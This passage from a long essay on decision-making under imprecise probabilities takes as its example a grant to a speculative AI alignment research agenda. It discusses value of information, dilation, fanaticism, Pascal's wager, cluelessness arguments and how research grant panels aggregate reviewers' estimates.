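Applying this to both ends of her original range changes it from 0.1–10 percent to about 0.8–47 percent. The agenda's expected value now ranges from 0.79 to 47 units, compared with the program's 1. Because the low end is still below 1, Γ-maximin still rules out the grant. A funder who began with a precise probability of 0.5 percent would have preferred the program before the pilot, but a positive result raises her probability to about 3.9 percent, so she should fund the agenda.

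A positive pilot result would change the choice under Γ-maximin only if it were about 10.1 times as likely for an agenda that would succeed as for one that would fail. If the range started at zero, no result could raise its lower bound. Passing more good agendas wouldn't be enough, because with 10 percent of the bad ones still passing, the ratio would reach only 10 even if every good one passed. If the pilot still passed 80 percent of good agendas, it would have to pass fewer than 7.9 percent of bad ones.

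A negative result lowers the range to about 0.02–2.4 percent, which still includes the break-even probability of 1 percent. Maximality therefore permits either choice after either result. Minimax regret requires the grant after either result, because even after a negative one the funder could lose at most 0.98 units by backing the agenda and 1.41 by rejecting it. The pilot therefore doesn't change what any of the three rules recommends when the funder applies them after seeing the result. However, a funder who uses the Hurwicz rule with a weight of 0.25 on the upper end values the agenda at about 12 units after a positive result and 0.6 after a negative one, so she should fund it only if the result is positive.

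Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, separates two questions that a funder might ask about such a study. One is how much the information is worth to someone who follows a particular rule. The other is how much it would be worth to people with precise probabilities, for each probability in the range. The results for the second question, assuming the pilot is free, are:

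| Precise chance of success | Expected value without the pilot | With the pilot | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.69 | 0.69 |
| 3% | 3.00 | 3.28 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

The pilot is worth nothing at either end of the range, because someone who puts the agenda's chance of success at 0.1 percent would choose the program whatever the result, and someone who puts it at 10 percent would still choose the agenda. The pilot is worth most at the break-even probability. Iskandar shows that the value of perfect information can also be highest inside the range, so an analyst who checks only the extreme estimates can miss the maximum.

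To answer the first question, Iskandar compares whole policies chosen before the information arrives. Funding the agenda only after a positive result has an expected value of 0.9 + 79.3p, which ranges from 0.98 to 8.83 units. Under Γ-maximin, the funder rejects this policy because it might be 0.02 units worse than the program, even though it might be 7.83 units better. This is even harder to defend than her rejection of the original grant, which at least avoided a possible loss of 0.9 units.

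Two positive pilots would persuade her, because if they are independent and equally accurate, they raise the bottom of her range to about 6 percent. The policy of funding the agenda only if both are positive is worth at least 1.05 units, so one free pilot is worth nothing to her and two are worth about 0.05 units.

All these figures assume that the funder knows how accurate the pilot is. She would normally learn that from earlier agendas that had similar pilots and then clearly succeeded or failed, but alignment research has few of those. If she knows only that the pass rate for failing agendas is between 5 and 20 percent, a positive result moves her range to about 0.4–64 percent. The bottom of that range is half what it was when she knew the rate was 10 percent.

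### Paying to avoid information

Evidence can also turn an exact probability into a range. Suppose a lab can pursue only one of the two rival agendas and chose between them by tossing a fair coin. It asks the funder for 10 units and will return 25 if it chose the right one. The funder doesn't know how the coin landed. The chance that the lab chose the right agenda is exactly 50 percent, whatever the chance that compact explanations exist. The grant therefore has an expected net gain of 2.5 units under every probability function in her set, and every rule requires her to make it.

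A colleague then offers to tell her which agenda the lab chose:

| What she learns | Chance that the lab is right | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 2.5 |
| It chose the explanation agenda | 10 to 80% | −7.5 to 10 |
| It chose the testing agenda | 20 to 90% | −5 to 12.5 |

Either answer replaces her exact probability with a wide range that has 50 percent well inside it. Philosophers and statisticians call this dilation. In the pilot study, by contrast, a positive result moved the range up and a negative one moved it down.

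Under Γ-maximin, the funder would reject the grant after either answer. Hearing the answer would therefore leave her with nothing, while not hearing it would leave her with an expected gain of 2.5 units. If she thinks ahead, she should be willing to pay up to 2.5 units to avoid hearing it. Elga credits Teddy Seidenfeld with first showing, in 2004, that Γ-maximin can require someone to pay to avoid relevant information. Elga thinks the rule escapes his argument about the two bets but is open to objection because of verdicts like this one.

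Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give a similar example with marbles in two urns. They contrast it with a theorem the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free evidence can never lower the expected value of a decision for someone with precise probabilities. She can pick the best option for each possible result, and the average value of those choices can't be lower than that of the single option she would pick without the evidence. Evidence is free in this sense only if learning it doesn't change what the options are worth, which rules out cases like hearing the end of a detective story you were about to read.

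Bradley and Steele explain what goes wrong by imagining the credal set as a committee. Suppose one member thinks there is an 80 percent chance that compact explanations exist. If she were deciding alone, she would want to know which agenda the lab chose. She would then fund the explanation agenda for a gain of 10 and reject the testing agenda, raising her expected gain from 2.5 units to 5. A member who puts the chance at 10 percent would do the opposite and expect 6.25. Each would want the information if the decision were hers, but both know that the committee will reject the grant once it learns the answer, so they agree that the committee is better off not knowing.

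The coin gives a cautious funder the same kind of hedge as betting on a randomly chosen color in an urn, and she loses that hedge if she hears the answer. This makes her reluctance to hear it easier to understand. But the lab has already made its choice, and what she hears changes neither its chance of being right nor her options.

She can avoid the problem if she settles on a policy in advance and sticks to it. Her best policy under Γ-maximin is to fund the lab whatever she hears, which is worth 2.5 units. On Iskandar's definition, free information can never have a negative value, because she can always choose a policy of ignoring it. Her best policy does ignore it, so the information is worth exactly zero to her. But if she applies the same rule again after hearing the answer, she will abandon the policy. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example of the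 investment that pays if a ball is yellow raises the same problem.

Maximality does somewhat better. It permits the funder to refuse the information, and even to pay to avoid it, but Bradley and Steele prove that it never requires her to refuse. After hearing the answer, she might choose as any of the committee members would. By Good's theorem, each member expects the information to be at least as good as ignorance if the funder then chooses as that member would. No member can therefore be sure that refusing it is better. For the member at 80 percent, refusing it for free gives an average gain of 2.5 units, while hearing the answer could give −2.5, 0, 2.5 or 5, depending on what the committee does next.

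Bradley and Steele conclude that a rule for imprecise credences should never make avoiding free evidence the only permitted choice, and that no plausible rule can guarantee more. Rules that rank every pair of options but violate the independence axiom, as Γ-maximin does, can all lead someone to pay to avoid free evidence. In the coin example, a funder using the Hurwicz rule would also pay if she put less than about 43 percent of the weight on the upper end, because she would then reject the grant after at least one of the two answers. Someone who thinks such payments are always irrational can take this as an argument for precise credences. Bradley and Steele acknowledge this way out but regard it as a last resort.

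The problem doesn't arise for every credal set. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes a class of sets, covering several common methods in statistics, for which a more informative experiment remains more valuable to someone who makes the cautious choice after seeing the data. The pilot study also avoids the problem, because every policy has its lowest expected value at the bottom of the range for the agenda's success. Dilation can leave the funder worse off when she learns which side of a disputed question her grant depends on, as happened with the lab's coin.

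## When the lowest success probability is zero, or the research could do harm

A speculative grant can pass Γ-maximin with better evidence or a larger payoff. When the lowest success probability was 0.1 percent, success had to be worth more than 1,000 times as much as the established program. If that probability were one in a million, success would have to be worth more than a million times as much. The rule raises the payoff a speculative grant needs, but the grant still passes if the payoff is large enough.

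Arguments about human extinction often involve payoffs that large. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, preventing an otherwise certain extinction is worth at least 10 million billion lives. A project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so would be worth 10,000 lives, twenty times as many as the safe $1 million grant in Coefficient Giving's example. Even under Γ-maximin, a funder who was sure the project's chance was at least that high would have to prefer it to the safe grant.

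This is a form of fanaticism. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson define fanaticism as the view that, for any good you could have for certain and any chance, however small, there is some finite good large enough that the chance of getting it is better. They report that many people find this absurd, but that the known ways of avoiding it have serious problems too.

If the lowest success probability is exactly zero, the agenda's lowest expected value is also zero, so Γ-maximin forbids the grant at any finite payoff, even if success would save everyone on Earth. When the range was 0.1 to 10 percent and success was worth 2,000 units, every rule required the grant. If the range is 0 to 10 percent instead, Γ-maximin forbids the grant and maximality permits the funder to reject it. Minimax regret still requires it, because she could lose at most 1 unit by funding the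 agenda and 199 by rejecting it.

For very large payoffs, then, Γ-maximin recommends funding an agenda if its lowest success probability is one in a trillion and rejecting it if that probability is zero, but no funder's evidence is good enough to tell those two figures apart. One proposal for avoiding fanaticism is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. A funder who rounded the bottom of her range to zero in this way and then applied Γ-maximin would have to reject the agenda at any payoff, even if the top of her range were 10 percent.

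### Why evidence can't raise a lower bound of zero

Updating leaves a probability of zero at zero, so no pilot result could raise the low end of a funder's range if it starts there. For example, a positive result from the earlier pilot study would change a range of 0–10 percent to 0–47 percent. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and it also explains why someone who started with the full range from 0 to 100 percent learned nothing from drawing green marbles.

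Leaving out zero doesn't solve the problem if the set still contains probabilities arbitrarily close to it. A positive result raises each of these, but some start too low for the rise to matter. To lift a probability from one in a billion to 1 percent, the funder would need a result about ten million times as likely if the agenda will succeed as if it will fail. For a probability of one in a trillion, the result would have to be about ten billion times as likely. However strong the result, some probabilities in the set stay below 1 percent, so Γ-maximin still forbids the grant. The only exception is a result that would be impossible if the agenda were going to fail, which pilot studies don't produce.

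### Pascal's wager as a test case

Philosophers have examined lower bounds of zero most closely in connection with Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for believing in God. In the argument, believers receive an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has finite value. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so for anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability, belief has infinite expected value and disbelief doesn't.

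In 2000 Alan Hájek argued that an agnostic can escape this argument if her probability for God's existence is a range that starts at zero. At zero, the infinite reward adds nothing to the expected value of belief, so disbelief is better if a secular life is happier than a religious one in a world without God. At every higher probability in the range, belief is better. Hájek concluded that rationality doesn't require her to believe.

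In *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, Duncan (2003) answers that the result depends on the decision rule. Minimax regret requires belief, because a disbeliever might miss an infinite reward. The Hurwicz rule also requires it, because any positive weight on an infinite upper value gives an infinite score. Γ-maximin favors disbelief if a secular life is happier than a religious one in a world without God, unless God penalizes disbelievers heavily enough. For example, if the penalty is 1,000 times the loss from believing falsely, the rule permits disbelief only if the agnostic's highest probability that God exists is at most one in 1,000.

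Neiva's *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities* applies five rules to the wager: Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance. If the probability range excludes zero, all five require belief. If it includes zero, only Γ-maximax always requires belief, and whether the others do depends on how the finite outcomes compare. Rinard's *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability* (2018) similarly argues that the wager succeeds if and only if the range excludes zero.

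The table below combines these results and adds a grant whose success is worth a million units, compared with 1 for the established program. The grant's range contains every success probability above zero, up to 10 percent. The table assumes that a secular life is happier if there is no God and that God doesn't penalize disbelief.

| Rule | Wager, range excludes zero | Wager, range includes zero | Grant, range approaches zero |
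|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | requires belief | forbids belief | forbids the grant |
| Maximality, E-admissibility, interval dominance | require belief | permit either | permit either |
| Minimax regret | requires belief | requires belief | requires the grant |
| Hurwicz rule | requires belief at any α above 0 | requires belief at any α above 0 | requires the grant if α is above 1/100,000 |
| Γ-maximax | requires belief | requires belief | requires the grant |

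The decision rules give the same verdicts for the grant, whose range excludes zero, as for a wager whose range includes it. An infinite reward outweighs everything else at any positive probability, so the believer only needs to exclude zero. But if success has a finite value, say a million units, the established program is still better at every probability below one in a million. The funder therefore needs a definite lower bound above zero, not just an assurance that success is possible.

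Assigning infinite value to success would be a bad way to justify the grant. Hájek and Jackson explain that in Pascal's wager, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe in God also has infinite expected value, and so does believing only if your ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. A funder who gave success infinite value would therefore have no reason to prefer funding the agenda outright to funding it only if she won such a lottery.

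### Whether zero belongs in the range

Duncan's other objection to Hájek's agnostic is that she is dogmatic, because no evidence could raise her lower probability above zero. Duncan isn't a believer, but he says he would change his mind if he heard a booming voice from above and then saw a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers, written in the sky. He also thinks it is irrational to refuse to pay even a penny for a bet that pays $100 million if God exists.

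The refusal follows only if the agnostic won't pay more than a bet's lowest expected value, as under Γ-maximin. Under maximality she may refuse but doesn't have to. A funder can still use the example to check her own range. If she thinks it would be a mistake to turn down a one-cent bet that pays $100 million if the agenda succeeds, every probability in her range should be above one in ten billion. If she is more confident that the agenda will succeed than that a particular ticket will win a million-ticket lottery, every probability should be above one in a million. Rinard's earlier argument about urns used comparisons like these to keep a range away from 100 percent, and they work equally well for keeping one away from zero.

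Neiva supports Duncan's objection and adds that if a range that includes zero narrowed to a single value, that value would have to be zero. He sees no good reason to rule out every other value from the start. He is less persuaded by a general ban on giving zero probability to anything that could have been true, because someone who learns a fact for certain should then give zero probability to its denial.

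Rinard thinks no rational person's range includes zero for a claim that is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false. According to Neiva, Rinard's principle is that every probability function in your set should give such a claim a higher probability than a contradiction. Part of ARC's agenda may concern mathematical claims that are necessarily true or necessarily false, so the principle might not cover it. But Hájek and Jackson point out that people with limited abilities shouldn't be certain whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, even though it is a claim of this kind. They also note that someone could obey the principle with an infinitesimal lower bound, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number. Raising the lower bound from zero to an infinitesimal would make no difference to a grant with a finite payoff, because an infinitesimal times a million is still infinitesimal.

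The best argument for including zero is that the agenda might be impossible. If some of the phenomena inside neural networks have no explanation that anyone could find, its chance of success is zero. But a funder who thinks the chance might be zero shouldn't necessarily include zero among her credences. Mogensen reports an example from James Joyce in which a coin is drawn from an urn where each coin biased toward one side has a counterpart equally biased toward the other. The coin's chance of landing heads could be anything, yet your credence that it will land heads should be exactly 50 percent.

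The same reasoning applies to the agenda. Suppose the funder thinks there is at least a 20 percent chance that its assumptions are true, and at least a 0.5 percent chance that it succeeds if they are. Multiplying these gives a lower bound of 0.1 percent, which already allows for an 80 percent chance that the agenda is impossible. Zero would belong in her range only if a reasonable reading of the evidence ruled out success completely. A proof that the agenda couldn't work would do that, but it would also make the top of the range zero. For an agenda that might have a 10 percent chance, a lower bound of zero usually means that the funder hasn't tried to find a better bound.

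### When the research could do harm

A grant's expected value can be negative if the research might do harm. Suppose the agenda has its original 0.1 to 10 percent chance of gaining 100 units and a 0 to 5 percent chance of losing 100. If the two probabilities vary independently, its expected value ranges from 0.1 − 5 = −4.9 units to 10 − 0 = 10 units.

Before the funder considered harm, the grant's expected value was positive at every probability in the range, so every rule ranked it above leaving the money unspent. Once harm is included, maximality permits the grant but no longer requires it, and Γ-maximin forbids it.

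| Comparison | Γ-maximin | Maximality | Hurwicz rule favors the grant if α is above | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm, against leaving the money unspent | requires | requires | any α | requires |
| Possible harm, against leaving the money unspent | forbids | permits either | 0.33 | requires |
| No harm, against the program | forbids | permits either | 0.09 | requires |
| Possible harm, against the program | forbids | permits either | 0.40 | requires |

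Minimax regret still favors the agenda over the program because the funder could lose up to 5.9 units by backing the agenda and up to 9 by rejecting it. If the chance of harm could be above 8.1 percent, backing the agenda could lose more than 9 units, and under this rule the funder should not make the grant.

A large possible benefit doesn't determine whether to fund the agenda if the possible harm is equally large. Suppose success is worth 2,000 units and harm is worth −2,000. The agenda's expected value then ranges from −98 to 200. Raising both stakes further would widen this range in both directions, so Γ-maximin would never require the grant and maximality would always permit rejecting it. Anyone who tries to justify a grant by its astronomical benefits therefore has to show that the research couldn't cause astronomical harm with a similar probability.

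The figure of −4.9 combines the lowest chance of success with the highest chance of harm, and the funder should check whether anyone could reasonably believe both. Research that produces nothing may also be unlikely to do damage. If harm is always half as likely as success, the agenda's expected value is between 0.05 and 5 units, and under every rule, funding it is again better than leaving the money unspent. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the funder only needs to know that success is more likely than harm, even if she can't estimate either.

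She might think that causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit of the same size. This could justify more caution, but she can reflect it in the values she assigns to outcomes instead of adopting a more pessimistic rule. If she counts each unit of harm double, the agenda's expected value ranges from −9.9 to 10. Minimax regret then favors the grant only slightly over leaving the money unspent, and if she gives harm slightly more weight, she should reject the grant.

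### Mogensen's argument that donors have no ranking

In this example the funder knew how large the harm could be and the upper limit of its probability. Mogensen argues that donors know neither once they count every effect of a donation. Saving children from malaria might make the population larger or smaller, since studies conflict on how far parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might strain the environment or speed up innovation. Either effect could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and by Bostrom's estimate a change of a trillionth of a percentage point is worth 100 lives.

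Mogensen thinks that almost all the difference in expected value between a charity that grants sick children's wishes and one that distributes malaria nets comes from their long-run effects, which the evidence leaves extremely unclear. A rational person's credal set should then include a probability function under which granting a wish does more good than distributing nets. Under maximality, an impartial donor who shares our evidence has no preference between the two charities. Mogensen extends the argument to efforts to reduce extinction risk, including from AI, because he thinks there is no good evidence of how well they work.

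A grant that every rule required can lose that support if the funder doesn't know how the options' side effects differ. If success is worth 2,000 units, the agenda is better than the program by between 1 and 199 units. Suppose each option also has obscure side effects worth anywhere from −100 to 100 units, and these vary independently. The difference now runs from −199 to 399, so maximality permits either choice. If the side effects were the same for both options, they would cancel out whatever their size, and every rule would still require the grant.

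A different rule would give her a ranking, but not a reliable one. With the same side effects, the agenda's lowest value is −98 and the program's is −99, so Γ-maximin requires the agenda. If the agenda's side effects could be as bad as −102 instead of −100, its lowest value would be −100 and the rule would forbid it. Minimax regret requires the agenda in both cases, but it would require the program if the agenda's side effects could be 600 units worse than the program's, with nothing else changed. Both rankings depend on the limits of the side effects, the figures the funder is least able to estimate.

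The weakest step in Mogensen's argument is the claim that the credal set must be so wide. He acknowledges that he can't prove it, partly because philosophers have no good general theory of how wide a set the evidence supports. Joyce's coin shows that the set can't simply include every chance that the evidence leaves open. Mogensen relies on intuition and thinks those who disagree have the burden of proof. It's hard to see why they should have all of it, since someone who claims that the side effects could outweigh a benefit of 199 units is also making a claim about their possible size and can reasonably be asked for evidence.

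### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni defends a similar conclusion without relying on credal sets. His argument, which he developed in a series of essays in 2025 and summarized in *Cluelessness*, begins with unawareness. Many consequences of an action haven't occurred to anyone, and people can imagine others only in vague outline. A funder who puts the chance of harm at 0 to 5 percent has considered only the kinds of harm she has thought of. The argument has three premises:

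- The normative premise: to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, you need to expect that an idealized version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
- The conceptual premise: if you understand the consequences too coarsely, you have no basis for expecting that one action's value would be higher than the other's, or that the two would be equal. In that case, neither exact expected values nor a best guess can justify a preference.
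- The empirical premise: our understanding of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on the basis of their total consequences. He told a reader that this is probably true today of every pair of actions, though much more evidence and better theories might change that for some pairs. He thinks honesty and compassion can still guide people, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

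If the argument succeeds, it doesn't give the funder a reason to prefer the established program to the agenda. The program's certain value of 1 unit was an assumption about its total effects, and a funder who can't estimate the agenda's total effects can't estimate the program's either. She also can't assume that leaving the money unspent is worth zero. DiGiovanni thinks saving resources for later also has unknown consequences.

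One common reply is that unknown effects cancel out, so a funder who has no idea whether they are good or bad should decide by the effects she can estimate. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which way the effects point is different from knowing that they balance. When someone discovers a new way that a project could do harm, the funder should also revise her view of the possibilities nobody has discovered yet, and these may then no longer balance. This is a good answer to anyone who says the effects must cancel. It is harder to refute someone who treats them as balanced because she judges that she has no more reason to expect harm than benefit.

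### Best guesses and where they stop

The conceptual premise is the most disputed. Lewis thinks the forecasting record supports best guesses here too. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has tested forecasters on such questions, and adds that people's intuitions might track something other than the truth, such as which possibilities they find interesting.

Following guesses that are right more often than not may still do harm on average if the wrong ones lose more than the right ones gain. Suppose a funder correctly judges which of two grants is better 51 percent of the time. If she gains 100 units when she is right and loses 100 when she is wrong, she gains 2 units on average by following her guesses. If she loses 110 when she is wrong, she loses 2.9 units on average. So being slightly better than chance isn't enough to justify following her guesses, though this doesn't show that she should ignore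 them. She would need evidence about how large her mistakes are as well as how often she makes them.

A stronger reply is that the argument would also undermine everyday choices, since people are never aware of everything that might happen. DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. He thinks a comparison becomes unjustified when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that this happens with total consequences but not with simpler problems. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) suggests testing this by starting with an easy case, such as a button certain to cause a catastrophe, and gradually making it more realistic. If a choice is still justified once the case is realistic, the empirical premise is false. Buhler doesn't try to find such a choice.

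*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* similarly objects that examples of hard questions support only the claim that people may be wrong, not the claim that nobody could form a reasonable expectation however carefully they investigated. This objection is stronger against DiGiovanni's conclusion about every pair of actions than against a claim about one grant. A funder could agree with him about two agendas with obscure effects and still think that some choices are clear enough to make.

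The replies have not persuaded the argument's defenders. Aldred and Tremlett report that the 2026 competition attracted 76 essays, and that the judges saw some promise in the winning essays but didn't significantly change their minds. Since the three judges included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, this is weak evidence about how convincing others would find the replies.

### Setting aside what the funder can't assess

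Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing as a way to handle obscure effects. It accepts that the funder is clueless about total consequences but rejects the normative premise. One of the winning essays defends a version of bracketing that they rejected.

The versions differ in what the funder does first. In bottom-up bracketing, she asks how the choice affects each person, ignores everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the rest. In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest group for which the total effect is clear and follows that. Suppose a grant would have these effects, compared with the alternative, under two probability functions:

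| Who is affected | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First person | −1 | 3 |
| Second person | 3 | −1 |
| Third person | −1 | −1 |
| Everyone in the distant future | −50 | 50 |
| Total | −49 | 51 |

Maximality permits either choice, because the total could be negative or positive. Under top-down bracketing, the funder should make the grant, because the first three people together gain 1 unit under both functions. Under bottom-up bracketing, she should reject it, because the effect is clear only for the third person, who loses.

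A serious drawback of bottom-up bracketing is that it would forbid the grant even if the grant had no effect on the distant future and did 1 unit of good under either function. The winning essay's defense, as DiGiovanni describes it, is that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so a total shouldn't override the only person with a clear complaint. DiGiovanni finds this approach more plausible than he used to, though he would apply it to people at particular moments instead of whole lives. Mogensen objects that the results can depend on how you identify people. If you name whoever would occupy a certain position under one option, the other option may be certain to be worse for the person with that name.

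How the funder groups effects can also determine whether she should make the original grant. Suppose she thinks the agenda would do between 2 and 200 units of good over the next twenty years, compared with 1 for the program, and she has no idea about its later effects. If she groups effects by time and brackets out everything after twenty years, every rule requires the grant. If she groups them by person instead, she may be unable to name anyone whom the agenda clearly helps, while the program clearly helps its patients, so she should choose the program. DiGiovanni thinks such groupings are often arbitrary. He also doubts that the best-motivated versions of bracketing would give much guidance, because even a malaria donation seems to help some people in the distant future and harm others.

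A funder's reason for rejecting the unawareness argument therefore affects what she should fund. Bracketing tends to favor near-term benefits. According to DiGiovanni, someone who relies on best guesses should instead look for the option that does best after she has considered as many indirect effects as possible, however strange. A funder would be inconsistent if she used bracketing to dismiss the agenda's possible harms but counted its benefits using a best guess about the distant future.

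## How donors and grant panels treat unknown odds

Foundations usually ask several reviewers and combine their opinions, and the method of combining them works much like a decision rule. Suppose five reviewers put the agenda's chance of success at 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 percent. Success is still worth 100 units and the established program is worth 1, so a reviewer favors the grant if her estimate is above 1 percent.

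| Panel procedure | Figure that decides | Verdict | Nearest decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer can veto | 0.1% | decline | Γ-maximin |
| One champion is enough | 10% | fund | Γ-maximax |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.88% | fund | expected value, with equal weight on each reviewer |
| Median | 1% | exact tie | majority vote |

The veto works more like maximality than Γ-maximin, with an added instruction to keep the current grant whenever maximality permits both choices. The lowest estimate determines the outcome here, as it does under Γ-maximin, but Γ-maximin favors the established program because its result is certain, while a veto favors whatever the foundation already funds. If the foundation were already funding the agenda and the panel had to approve a switch to the program, the reviewers who estimated 3 and 10 percent would veto the switch.

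A panel that lets one champion approve a grant acts on the highest estimate of the agenda's chance of success, as Γ-maximax does. E-admissibility would also permit funding on the strength of one favorable estimate, but it could permit rejection too, whereas under the panel's rule the champion's support is enough to approve the grant. If every proposal has a champion, the panel will approve more grants than it can afford.

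The mean treats the five estimates as equally likely to be right. The most hopeful reviewer supplies 2 of the 2.88 percentage points, but the decision depends on her less than that share suggests, because the mean would stay above 1 percent if her estimate were anything above 0.6 percent. The median does not reflect how far apart the estimates are. It would still be 1 percent if the highest estimate were 90 percent, but a sixth estimate of 0.9 percent would lower it enough to turn the tie into a rejection.

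A panel also differs from a credal set in that its range depends on how many people the foundation asks, even when the evidence about the agenda is the same. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 20 percent chance of putting an agenda below the break-even probability. If any reviewer can veto it, the agenda has a 51 percent chance of passing a panel of three but only an 11 percent chance of passing a panel of ten. A larger panel has the opposite effect when an agenda needs only one champion. If each reviewer independently has a 20 percent chance of supporting the agenda, it has a 49 percent chance of finding a champion among three reviewers and an 89 percent chance among ten.

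Some of the disagreement on grant panels is noise. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an analysis of Australian grant scores in which 59 percent of the 620 funded projects would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. Only 9 percent of all 2,705 applications won funding under every draw of reviewers. A funder who includes every reviewer's estimate in her credal set therefore risks treating careless guesses as reasonable readings of the evidence.

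### What real panels ask and average

Most panels don't ask for probabilities. Until 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of life sciences research, had reviewers score most research proposals on five criteria and then give each an overall score from 1 to 9. Reviewers now score only two broader factors and still give an overall score. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, note that under the older process the NIH never asked reviewers how likely a project was to meet its goals, and that reviewers were free to mark down a valuable project because it was unlikely to succeed. According to Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, the NIH averaged the overall scores and funded proposals in order of their average until the money ran out, departing from that order about 5 percent of the time.

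Averaging scores can give a different result from averaging probabilities. Suppose the five reviewers use a logarithmic scale, so that going from 0.1 to 1 percent earns as many points as going from 1 to 10 percent. Their average score then corresponds to the geometric mean of their estimates, 0.98 percent, which is just below the break-even probability, so the agenda fails. The arithmetic mean of the same estimates was almost three times the break-even probability.

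Discussion can move a panel that averages scores closer to giving each member a veto. Franzoni and Stephan describe experiments by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues in which negative evaluations by other panel members strongly influenced reviewers' scores, but positive ones did not. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, similarly found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores better than its strengths did. Their reviewers judged mock evaluations, and a reviewer's risk tolerance did not predict her scores.

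Observational evidence supports the same conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025) quotes the abstract of Azoulay and Greenblatt's study of more than 100,000 NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how disruptive the work was and how far investigators moved from their earlier research. On every measure, the NIH renewed risky grants at markedly lower rates, after controlling for differences between investigators, grants and institutions.

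None of this shows that panels dislike ambiguity in particular. A disruptive project may have had fairly clear odds, and a panel could reject it because those odds were poor. Franzoni and Stephan illustrate the distinction with two proposals that a reviewer gives a 20 percent chance of success. One uses a method that has worked about a fifth of the time, and the other is so new that the reviewer is guessing. If success would be equally valuable in both cases, the proposals get the same expected-value score, but Franzoni and Stephan expect most people to prefer the first.

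They propose asking reviewers who can estimate a project's odds for the value and probability of its main result and of any by-product. The funder would then calculate the score, so that a reviewer couldn't dismiss a valuable project just because it would probably fail. Their printed formula counts the case in which both results occur twice, because it adds a separate term for that case. A project with a 1 percent chance of producing 100 units and an independent 50 percent chance of a by-product worth 1 unit has an expected value of 1.5 units, but their formula gives about 2.0.

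By-products can still change a decision. If the agenda were certain to produce a tool or dataset worth 0.95 units, its lowest expected value would rise from 0.1 to 1.05, and even Γ-maximin would require the grant. Franzoni and Stephan's main example of a by-product comes from IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice to observe neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. The team first put its instruments in ice too shallow for their purpose, then realized they had built the world's most sensitive supernova detector.

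Franzoni and Stephan suggest that reviewers flag proposals that nobody knows enough to assess. If the value of success is clear but the odds are not, they say the funder should shortlist projects by that value, then pay for them in stages, with more money once a team reaches a milestone. In 1988, for example, when nobody could say whether a telescope in the ice would work, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave the researchers behind IceCube $50,000 to study how clear the ice was. If both the value and the odds are unclear, Franzoni and Stephan suggest giving universities general funding to explore.

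Franzoni and Stephan describe these proposals as untested. Shortlisting by potential value rewards applicants for promising more, a particular problem in a field where some people claim that success would save everyone on Earth. Staged funding also requires a rule for deciding whether to fund the second stage. Under Γ-maximin, even a positive pilot result can leave the decision unchanged, so a panel that gives every member a veto could pay for many first stages and never approve a second.

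### When scientists prefer disagreement

Carson and colleagues asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to act as funders and each rank four real projects. The researchers saw each project's title and abstract, along with 30 invented reviewer scores and the average and spread of those scores. On average, they accepted a mean score 0.1 points worse in exchange for an increase of 1 in the variance, a measure of how much the reviewers disagreed. This preference for disagreement was stronger among researchers whose own work was closer to the project.

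In a second experiment, participants chose a portfolio and then learned that their budget had changed. Those whose budget shrank tended to cut the projects that reviewers disagreed about, but those whose budget grew didn't add noticeably more of them. About 10 percent of funding decisions changed when the preferences of the researchers closest to each field were applied to four sets of scores.

These researchers may not have liked ambiguity for its own sake. If all five reviewers of the alignment agenda put its chance of success at 1 percent, it would be worth 1 unit. When their estimates run from 0.1 to 10 percent, the median is still 1 percent, but the agenda is worth 2.88 units at the mean. Disagreement can therefore be a good sign for a funder who maximizes expected value, as long as the hopeful reviewers might be right. The researchers' choices were also hypothetical, and they show what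 scientists want to fund rather than which projects succeed.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used a version called the decisive vote since 2017 in the Villum Experiment, a program for unconventional ideas. Three members of an international panel independently rate each anonymous proposal, and each panel member can cast one decisive vote (Villum Fonden, *Villum Experiment selection process*, 2025). Villum Fonden (2022) told reviewers to save this vote for a truly extraordinary application.

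Villum Fonden tries to fund every proposal that receives a decisive vote, and its board needs strong arguments to refuse one, according to the foundation's description of the program. Grants run for up to two years and are worth 1 to 2 million Danish kroner, so a champion who is wrong can waste only one modest grant.

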